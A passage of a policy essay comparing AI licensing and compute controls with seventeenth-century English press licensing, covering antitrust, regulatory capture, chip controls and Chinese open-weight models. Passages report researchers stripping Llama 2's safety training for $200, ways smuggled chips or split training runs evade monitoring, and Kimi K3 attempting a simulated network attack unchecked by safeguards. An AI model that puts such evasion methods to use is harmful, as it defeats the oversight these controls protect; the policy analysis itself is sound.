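Some lawyers think the companies could manage without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. That would probably protect shared testing, but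 it would be less likely to protect an agreed limit on how fast the companies improve their products, which is the part of the plan that matters most to Amodei.

Parliament made a similar exemption in 1624. It declared most royal monopolies void but spared printing patents and the privileges of trading companies, so the Stationers kept theirs. An antitrust waiver would resemble the Company's privileges more than a model licence would, because it would let rivals agree on matters they would otherwise have to compete over. But Amodei asked only for permission to hold certain conversations, whereas the Company could exclude others from the trade.

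### Concentration without a charter

The Crown created the Company's monopoly by law, whereas AI became concentrated before anyone needed a licence, mainly because training is so expensive. *Certified Safe* puts the most expensive training run of 2017 at $600,000. By 2024 the best models cost over $100 million each, and on that trend one would cost $1 billion by 2027.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares of a market. Khan's count of about five frontier developers is enough for a rough minimum. If all five had equal shares, the index would be

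5 × 20² = 2,000,

and any unequal split would make it higher. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. This assumes that frontier models are a market of their own. If customers would happily switch to a cheaper open-weight model, the market is larger and the index lower.

The real split is probably unequal. Byrne describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the largest players "by some distance", and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. But the leader can change quickly, whereas the Company's leading families held their best titles for generations. Anthropic's annual revenue rate in August was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025, and Karpf thinks it is now beating OpenAI.

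English printing was probably less concentrated than frontier AI, because the Company's members ran dozens of separate businesses, though the law protected them all from outside competitors. AI companies have no such protection, so critics can't blame licensing for the concentration that already exists, but they can argue that it would make that concentration last. Today, a cheaper way to train models could let a small company catch up within months, and a licensing rule might take that chance away.

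Amodei made roughly the opposite argument on X in August. He thinks AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because the companies with the most computing power will build the best models. He says publishing the weights helps only a little, since people still need chips to run them. If he is right, leaving the industry unregulated won't keep it open, but that doesn't mean a licence would help.

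### Who would search the rivals?

The Stationers' Company's search powers have no direct counterpart in AI. No AI company can enter a competitor's offices and seize its models, and nobody has seriously proposed allowing this. A proposed industry body might be a closer counterpart.

In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and that can fine them or expel them from the business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the new body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that AI companies would fund it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. By mid-September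 three of the companies that such a body would judge had begun to design one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

If membership were compulsory, a newcomer would need the approval of an organisation that its largest competitors fund, which would be uncomfortably like the Stationers' Company. Much would depend on who runs and supervises the organisation. FINRA's rules give members of the public more board seats than the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The Company's governing court consisted of stationers, and after 1641 it had little supervision until Parliament intervened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also predicts that such design choices will decide whether an AI version works.

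### Exemptions, auditors and speed limits

Amodei answers the charge of capture mainly by saying that Anthropic tries to make its proposals hardest on the leading companies, including itself. The California law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some information about their models and report serious safety incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold, and Anthropic objected to it. Amodei also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, which would help companies trying to catch up.

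This answers the first stage of the capture argument fairly well, because a start-up below the threshold has much less to do. But a threshold moves the problem to companies that are about to cross it. In the earlier example, a company with revenue just over $500 million would suddenly face a bill equal to 10% of that revenue, just as it was becoming a serious rival. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as companies grow.

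Exemptions for small companies also do little to help the developers of powerful open-weight models, since many of those developers are large. Amodei supports testing these models too as they approach the frontier. An official who required safeguards that nobody can remove would in effect ban open-weight models. Anthropic, which sells access to its models through its own servers, would then face less competition from free ones. Such a ban may still be the right policy for a model that could help to make a biological weapon, but it is where Anthropic's interests and its safety proposals coincide most closely.

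The second answer is independent auditors, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent for long. If Anthropic offers new staff about $400,000 and an evaluator working beside them earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that bank supervisors do better because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines.

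This is a good objection to voluntary auditing. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asks governments in the essay to make the evaluators compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

He also proposed a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build its successors. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself. Supporters can fairly ask why a company would try to capture a regulator to slow its own work. Critics can reply that a limit on everyone does little harm to the company in front. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks and Byrne point out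 that Anthropic could slow down alone at any time.

Byrne and Sacks are right about that, but a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. A sincere company and a self-interested one would therefore both prefer a rule that binds everybody. The Stationers' petition of 1643 also asked for such rules, including limits on their own apprentices and printing houses and severe examiners for their own books. So a company's request for rules that bind it doesn't prove that it is sincere.

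Kahn's simpler reply is that some capture may be worth tolerating. Large restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants, and the rules have made their food safer. The comparison helps less with AI, because a kitchen inspection costs little and the inspector can recognize a problem without the chef's help.

### What would show capture

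Critics accuse Anthropic of two different things. Sacks thinks it wants rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply, while Karpf thinks it wants oversight too weak to restrain it. Both could be true of a rule that requires a lot of paperwork and stops nothing, but the two accusations usually imply different behaviour. The company Sacks describes would ask for low thresholds and a powerful agency, whereas the one Karpf describes would ask for friendly auditors and small penalties.

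Neither account fully fits Anthropic's record. Its request for a higher threshold in SB 1047 counts against Sacks's account, as does its 2024 letter on the bill, which asked California to drop a proposed new agency and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. The letter supports Karpf's account. But his account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a release, since that power would hurt Anthropic more than most companies.

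The best evidence about motive would come from choices that cost a company money and bring it no advantage over its rivals. Letting evaluators in before the law required it is a small example. Private lobbying would reveal more than public essays, so legislators should publish the amendments that each company asks for. It would be strong evidence of capture if a company praised strict rules in public while its lobbyists asked for exemptions that only it could use. Timing is weaker evidence. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic suggested a slowdown days after filing to go public. That could be marketing, but warning investors about a slowdown would be an unlikely way to raise the share price.

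So far, Anthropic has had less success than the word "capture" implies. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside his company. In one partial success for him, the White House and the industry agreed on voluntary commitments that he says recommend steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

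Motives would matter less once a licensing law existed. Many stationers probably did hate heresy, but the Company still used its powers to protect its titles. A sincere AI company could likewise end up with a regulator that protects it, because officials see its engineers every week and have never met the founders of its future rivals. Legislators could check for this by comparing how long large and small applicants wait, how often each is refused, and how many new companies enter the market after the law takes effect. If the agency always found the leading companies' models safe and kept newcomers waiting for months, it would look captured.

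## Control through scarce equipment: printing presses and AI chips

A licenser could refuse only the books that printers brought to him. To stop unlicensed books, English governments tried to control who owned a press, who made type and who learned the trade. Many supporters of AI licensing similarly want to control the chips used to train AI models.

### Rationing presses and printers

In the preamble to the Licensing Act, Parliament declared that there was "no surer meanes" of preventing seditious books than to reduce the number of presses. The Act, reproduced in full in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, capped master printers at twenty and type founders at four. It also limited apprentices, presumably so that fewer people would know how to print. A former Master or Upper Warden of the Stationers' Company could have three, and the most junior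 masters only one. A first conviction barred a printer from his trade for three years. If he left his name off a book, officials also had to make his press and type unusable.

Printing was easier to control because the trade was concentrated in one place. According to British History Online's *Industries*, almost every London printer worked within the City. Outside London, the Act added only York to the two university towns where printing was allowed, and the archbishop of York licensed books of divinity there.

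The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* let the Company's officers keep their power of search, but required them to get a special warrant from the king or a Secretary of State before entering the house of a peer or of anyone outside the book trades. A press in a grocer's cellar was therefore probably safer from search than one in a known printing house.

Parliament also blamed much of the "secret Printing in corners" on printers who had no work, so it made any master without a journeyman hire one who asked for a job, even if there was nothing for him to do. A journeyman who refused an offer went to prison for at least three months. Child, in a study of the Stationers' Company's decline, quotes Roger L'Estrange's view that printers without lawful work "are forced to play the knaves in corners, or want bread".

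L'Estrange wanted to cut the number of master printers in London from about sixty to twenty, which would have put most of them out of business. *A Short History of English Printing, 1476-1898* (Plomer, 1900) describes his plan to support them with a relief fund, paid for by fining the booksellers who had sold illegal sermons. L'Estrange evidently understood that a cap on printers would give more people a reason to print illegally.

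### The caps and the head counts

Officials found it much harder to enforce limits on printing presses than to set them. In 1615 the Stationers' Company limited the City of London to nineteen presses, but British History Online describes such attempts as mostly ineffectual. Plomer reproduces several later lists of printers, which can be compared with the law.

| Date | Legal limit | Printers at work |
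|---|---|---|
| 1649 | The 1637 limit of 20 had lapsed | 60, including a few at Oxford, Cambridge and York |
| Early 1660s | 20 in London, under the new Act | About 60 in London |
| July 1668 | 20 in London, plus exempt printers | 26 London houses with 65 presses, and three more printers facing prosecution |

The number of printing houses was closer to the Act's cap in 1668 than in the early 1660s, but the Act probably had little to do with this. Three of the 26 houses in 1668 belonged to royal printers and one to John Streater, whom the Act exempted by name, so the cap applied to 22, two more than it allowed. L'Estrange reported that eighty printers, apparently including workmen, had died in the plague of 1665, and the Great Fire ruined eight London masters a year later. Child puts the number of master printers in 1668 somewhat higher, at 35, and attributes the fall from sixty or seventy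 in 1660 to the same two disasters.

Some printers ignored the rules. James Flesher had five presses in 1668, although even a former Master of the Company could keep only three without a bishop's permission. John Darby, one of the three printers whom officials planned to indict, kept printing for years and produced a satire by Andrew Marvell that annoyed the government. Plomer says new men set up presses every year. They were breaking the law, because the 1665 renewal of the Act, whose text is on British History Online, kept it in force until the end of the next Parliament's first session. Plomer mistakenly thought that Parliament had let the Act lapse after 1665.

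A press was fairly easy to get and to hide. Carpenters, joiners and smiths could make one, which is why Parliament ordered them to tell the Stationers' Company before they did. Presses were worked by hand, and the smallest shops in the survey of 1668 had one press and one workman. Thomas Leach didn't own his press. Printers could also move from town to town. Stephen Bulkley printed in York, then Newcastle, then Gateshead, and later returned to York.

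Illegal books could also be very profitable. L'Estrange calculated that booksellers had made £3,300, after paying for paper and printing, on twelve printings of the farewell sermons of ministers who had left the Church of England. At a thousand copies each, that is

£3,300 ÷ 12 = £275

for every printing, whereas the fine for setting up a press without telling the Company was £5. Printers took more of the risk and less of the profit. John Twyn received 40 shillings in advance for a pamphlet that the government considered treasonable, and in 1664 he was hanged for it.

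Twyn had two presses, no more than the Act allowed a master printer. He printed at night, and by the time the searchers got in, he had broken up nearly all the type. A complete register of presses wouldn't have shown what he was printing.

Type was harder to get than presses. Plomer counts only three London foundries of any note in the later seventeenth century, fewer than the four the Act allowed. In 1710, after licensing had ended, the founder Thomas James went to Holland to buy better letters, and some of the Dutch founders refused to sell to him at any price. He eventually found a willing seller and came home with 3,500 matrices, the moulds for casting letters. This makes type a better candidate than the press for what policy writers call a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets a regulator control everything downstream. But type lasted a very long time. The printer of a famous Bible of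 the 1650s used a typeface that John Day had cut in the previous century, so a government that stopped the supply of new type might have waited decades for a shortage.

### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through compute. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can easily copy the first two once they are public. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop people from having them. The paper identifies four properties that make chips a good target for regulation.

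- Large groups of them are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a large building.
- They are excludable. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use all of its capacity at the same time.
- They are quantifiable. An official can count them and look up how fast they work.
- They come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and Nvidia designs most of them.

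With this control, a government could find out who can train a frontier model, direct computing power to projects it favours, or cut off a company that breaks the rules. Parliament wanted much the same from its register of presses, but any carpenter could build a press, whereas nobody can build an advanced AI chip in a workshop. Sastry and colleagues think even a secret factory for untraced chips would be extremely hard to set up.

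Chip controls could also exempt almost everyone. The Licensing Act covered every press in England, including those that printed only almanacs. AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A government could therefore regulate them without regulating phones or laptops. Sastry and colleagues want the law to exempt small-scale computing explicitly.

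Regulators would still face the difficulty that officials had with Twyn. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its chips are calculating, and most large data centres do ordinary work. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. A cloud company already knows how much computing it sells to each customer, so it can often rule out a big training run without reading the customer's files. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these reports would attract spies and that officials with power over so much computing could misuse it.

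Military data centres could become the equivalent of the peers' houses. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in these centres, and an international agreement would be weak if each side suspected the other of hiding a large cluster there.

### Thresholds, export licences and locks in 2026

Rules based on compute thresholds have spread further than any of the stricter controls, though none of those described here makes a company wait for permission to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone had yet used. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, because small specialised models can be dangerous too. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union presumes that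 a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU could enforce those duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies from 10²⁶ operations.

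The United States requires licences to export its most advanced chips to China. It has tightened these controls several times since 2022, but it has also relaxed them, and by July 2026 it had approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200. Beijing then discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying the H200 to support Chinese chipmakers, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them.

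Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired. China's best models came closer to America's during three years of restrictions, and in their view the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a country without access to chips would have a stronger reason to develop its own. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment in particular still cause costly delays, but argues that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

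Chips most resemble books and presses in how they can be smuggled. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of restricted chips have reached countries that aren't supposed to have them. A chip is small and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, costs tens of thousands of dollars, so it is worth smuggling. Barnett adds that smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow. A buyer who can't smuggle chips can sometimes rent them from a data centre in another country or use a larger number of weaker chips that the rules allow.

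A secret printer could produce an entire illegal book with one press, but someone training a frontier model on smuggled chips needs thousands of them and must connect, power and cool them in one place. Engineers are getting better at splitting a training run between distant sites, which would remove some of this difficulty. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster and asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic that a split run would create. He admits that a competent group might disguise this traffic.

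He also wants governments to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. This closely resembles confining the presses to London. It would make inspection much easier but would also leave small developers dependent on a few big companies, as authors once depended on licensed printers.

Some researchers would put the control inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe several designs that came out of a workshop in August 2024. One would let a chip prove where it is, so that its owner could show that nobody had smuggled it. A common way to do this is to time the chip's replies to a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most

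0.005 seconds × 300,000 km per second ÷ 2 = 750 km

away. Another design would limit how many chips an owner can connect, much as the Act limited a master printer to two presses. In a third, the chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which its owner would have to renew.

English law had no equivalent to a lock built into the equipment. The £300 bond deterred a printer only if he feared losing the money, and his press could still print illegal books. A chip with a reliable lock would stop by itself. But a hostile government might learn to operate a lock meant for officials, and an owner with a well-equipped laboratory may be able to remove it. O'Gara and colleagues treat tampering and privacy as unsolved problems. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that the tools for checking what chips are doing were still prototypes. A government relying on them today would therefore have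 to send inspectors as well.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion weights and wants to train it on 15 trillion word-pieces. By the usual rule of thumb, the training will need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian one of 10²⁶.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that the requirement falls to a third every year. It will reach 10²⁵ after

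log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

From then on, a company could train a model with that ability without crossing even the lower threshold.

Until recently, a common estimate was that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives roughly that rate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Newer estimates are often higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, gives a higher estimate still.

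| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 2.1 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 7 months |
| 60× (MIRI) | Just under 7 months |

All these numbers are uncertain, because researchers have to guess how much compute many models used and they measure ability with tests that developers may have trained their models to pass. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one simple method, if used carelessly, could give an estimated improvement of 5¹² times a year, or more than 200 million. Epoch AI's author jokes that his own estimate may be arbitrary.

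A small developer may also gain less than the averages imply, for two reasons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement comes from a few changes that help most when a developer uses a lot of compute. Other savings come from distillation, which works only if somebody has already built a better model to copy. A government that held back the leaders would therefore slow some of their imitators too.

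Even so, the long-run effect could be dramatic. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in practice, and that a training run lasts 100 days. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the equipment needed for the same ability shrinks like this:

| Years from now | Operations | Chips | Power for the chips and their servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 37 megawatts |
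| 1 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.7 megawatts |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 290 | 370 kilowatts |
| 3 | 10²³ | 29 | 37 kilowatts |

The first run needs a large data centre and a small power station. The last needs four servers, which would fit in the kind of cellar where Parliament expected to find a press. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost less than a million dollars. At the threefold rate, getting from the first run to the last would take a little over six years. Nobody knows whether progress can continue at this pace, and the fall may stop long before then. As long as it continues, the best argument against comparing chips to presses gets weaker every year for any particular ability.

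Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more companies and eventually universities. Even if they leave it alone, it will cover more models over time, because the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while missing a dangerous one that a clever developer trained with less compute.

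Sastry and colleagues answer part of this well by arguing that the most capable model of any year will still need an enormous amount of compute. If new dangers appear in that model first, officials will see them before small groups can reproduce them. The delay may be only a year or two, but people could use it to prepare defences where possible.

Barnett wants to slow the fall in the compute needed for training. Under the plan he analyses, governments would ban training above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They might also track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. He is probably right that a compute limit meant to last for years would need something like this. But a policy that began with control of equipment would then extend to scientific papers, as American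 atomic energy law does. The argument that chip controls leave speech alone therefore becomes weaker the longer the controls need to last.

### Copying and running a finished model

A press was a machine for making copies. By limiting presses, the English government could hope to restrict the thousandth copy of a book as well as the first, since printers needed a press for both. AI chips are necessary mainly to create a model, and nobody needs one to copy it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, the transfer takes

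8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

a little over two hours.

Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. According to Barnett, a frontier model that needs 10,000 or even 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. A rule that covers only large clusters will miss most people who have the weights. They can also change the model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Afterwards, the model answered the great majority of harmful requests.

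The number of chips someone has still limits how much they can do with a stolen or published model. A company that serves millions of users needs a data centre, and so does a criminal who wants to run thousands of hacking agents at once. Some models also do better when they compute for longer before answering, which favours whoever has more chips. But limited access to chips offers little protection if the danger is a recipe for a pathogen, since one copy of the model might need to produce it only once.

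Officials can't easily undo a mistake either. Developers save many copies of a model's weights during training and spread them over many machines, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. English officials who burned books at least knew what they had seized, although they could rarely be sure they had found every copy.

Chip controls therefore suit some kinds of AI licence much better than others. They could be effective in enforcing a training licence, because a company without permission would struggle to hide a run that used tens of thousands of chips. They could also help enforce a release licence against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because officials could find and disconnect those servers. They would do very little to enforce a ban on publishing weights after somebody had published them.

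## Presses abroad and foreign open-weight models

Parliament could cap the number of presses in London, but it had no authority over those in Amsterdam. Any government that licensed books at home had to deal with foreign printers who made money from books it had refused to license. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights now pose a similar problem for the United States, and critics of AI licensing often treat these models as proof that licensing in one country is pointless.

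### From a Swiss press to a French bookshop

The fullest records of this trade come from the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), an eighteenth-century Swiss publisher and wholesaler. *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe* (Darnton, 2012) describes it as one of a ring of publishers around France that stretched from Amsterdam and Brussels through the Rhineland and Switzerland to Avignon. They sold cheap pirated editions of legal books into France, along with books that could not pass the censor. Avignon was a major centre of pirate publishing even though it belonged to the Pope, whose officials kept the Index of Prohibited Books.

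When the STN printed a book, it often swapped much of the edition for other publishers' books, so it could offer far more titles than it printed. French booksellers ordered from its catalogues, or asked for books they knew only from letters and rumour. The widow Baritel, a bookseller in Lyon, for example, ordered "Portraits des Chartreux" when she wanted a pornographic novel about the Carthusians' doorkeeper. Foreign publishers smuggled the books into France. History Today's *Any Book You Like* describes the smuggling networks as extensive and professionally organised. The bookseller paid with a note that might not fall due for twelve or eighteen months. Until the books reached a reader, customs officers in Paris could confiscate them and the police could raid the shop.

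Simon Burrows and other researchers at Leeds counted 413,000 sales in the STN's accounts, covering some 4,000 editions. France took 37% of the business, or about

0.37 × 413,000 ≈ 153,000 sales.

This includes legal and pirated books as well as forbidden ones, and it misses books that reached France through other wholesalers. Pierre Gosse of The Hague sold most of his books in France and England, but the researchers' map shows his purchases in The Hague. Burrows and Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, ask whether the STN was typical of the trade or just a provincial Swiss business. Nobody can really settle this, because no other publisher of the kind left comparable archives.

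Many of the STN's customers placed one or two orders and then gave up because transport cost too much, the books came too slowly or another supplier offered better terms. Strict border controls could evidently do a foreign publisher a lot of damage. In June 1783 the French government virtually closed the market to Swiss publishers by requiring imported books to go through Paris for inspection, wherever the buyer lived. The STN went partly bankrupt the next year, though Darnton thinks there were several reasons, and by 1789 it had stopped printing.

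### The English import rules

England's foreign suppliers were mostly Dutch. In 1687 the Amsterdam printer Joseph Athias announced that he had printed more than a million Bibles for England and Scotland, according to the encyclopedia entry *Athias, Joseph and Immanuel*. He may have exaggerated, but even a tenth of that number would have been a large trade.

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* banned imports of books wholly or mostly in English. The ban covered even English Bibles, whose text the government did not object to, and books that a London printer had already published lawfully. Parliament gave two reasons: printing was an English trade that deserved encouragement, and foreign presses were sending over seditious pamphlets. Another clause protected the owners of exclusive printing rights. Anyone who imported a book that infringed them lost the copies and also owed 6s. 8d. (a third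 of a pound) for each, so 3,000 illegal Bibles could cost the importer £1,000 in fines. The Crown got half of the fine, and the owner of the right got the other half if he sued within six months.

Foreigners needed a bishop's special licence to import or sell books in any language, unless they belonged to the London book trade or had trained in it. A merchant importing permitted books had to give the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London a written catalogue of them. The bales then had to stay shut until a scholar chosen by the bishop and at least one member of the Stationers' Company came to inspect them. A customs officer who released the books before this inspection lost his job.

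The House of Commons pointed out in 1695 that an officer couldn't follow the rule against opening a packet of books without the inspectors, because he couldn't know that it contained books until he had opened it. The system therefore relied on merchants to declare their books, which smugglers had no reason to do. Honest importers faced the paperwork and delay. The Stationer at the inspection also had a reason to look for pirated copies of his Company's titles.

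### How far behind the open-weight models are

A Dutch printer could match a London one, but Chinese AI companies are still behind the American leaders. Researchers usually measure the gap by counting back from the day a company publishes a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an earlier index. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

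| Model | Weights published | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |

The lags aren't strictly comparable. CAISI included two tests whose questions were not public, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the answers. This may be why the lag it measured is the longest. A lag also grows until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka notes that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

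A general score can also hide a much larger gap in a dangerous skill. In July the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The most serious result was an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's computer, which the best American models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

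Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. If one in ten is its true success rate, someone who runs ten more attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

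of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be much harder to attack.

### What the 61% figure measures

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models. It measures traffic in tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads and writes. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of this traffic at the end of 2024. For 2026, they put the share at about 61%, counting only the top models.

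The 61% is therefore a share of the tokens that went through the most popular models on one website. If those models handled half of OpenRouter's traffic, the Chinese ones among them would account for

0.61 × 0.5 ≈ 31%

of the total. The figure leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, as well as everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, so it could mislead in either direction about AI use as a whole.

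Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to programmers. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. It quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that American firms use the Chinese models disproportionately for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use far more tokens than a person asking questions. The figure is good evidence that many American programmers have switched to cheaper Chinese models, but it doesn't show that most people have. The trend continued, and in one week in mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

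### The week of the Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. On 14 June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new model as free from the risk of export controls. Krikorian notes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code the same week.

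Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as a deliberate reply to Washington. That may be true of the advertising, but models take so long to train that these would have been released anyway. They also weren't full substitutes for Fable 5. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release but behind the American frontier, and on the index that yaroslavvb used, it scored 51 against 60 for Fable 5. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could still get a model several months behind it, which was good enough for a lot of work.

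### The open letter of July 2026

The argument over banning foreign open-weight models started with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, promising to publish the weights by the 27th. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

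On 24 July, four days after reports that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outsiders look for flaws. They conceded that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought attackers would have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally good models. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

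Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also stood to gain because every additional model creates demand for its chips (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they compete with open models. Anthropic was then the only frontier company that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

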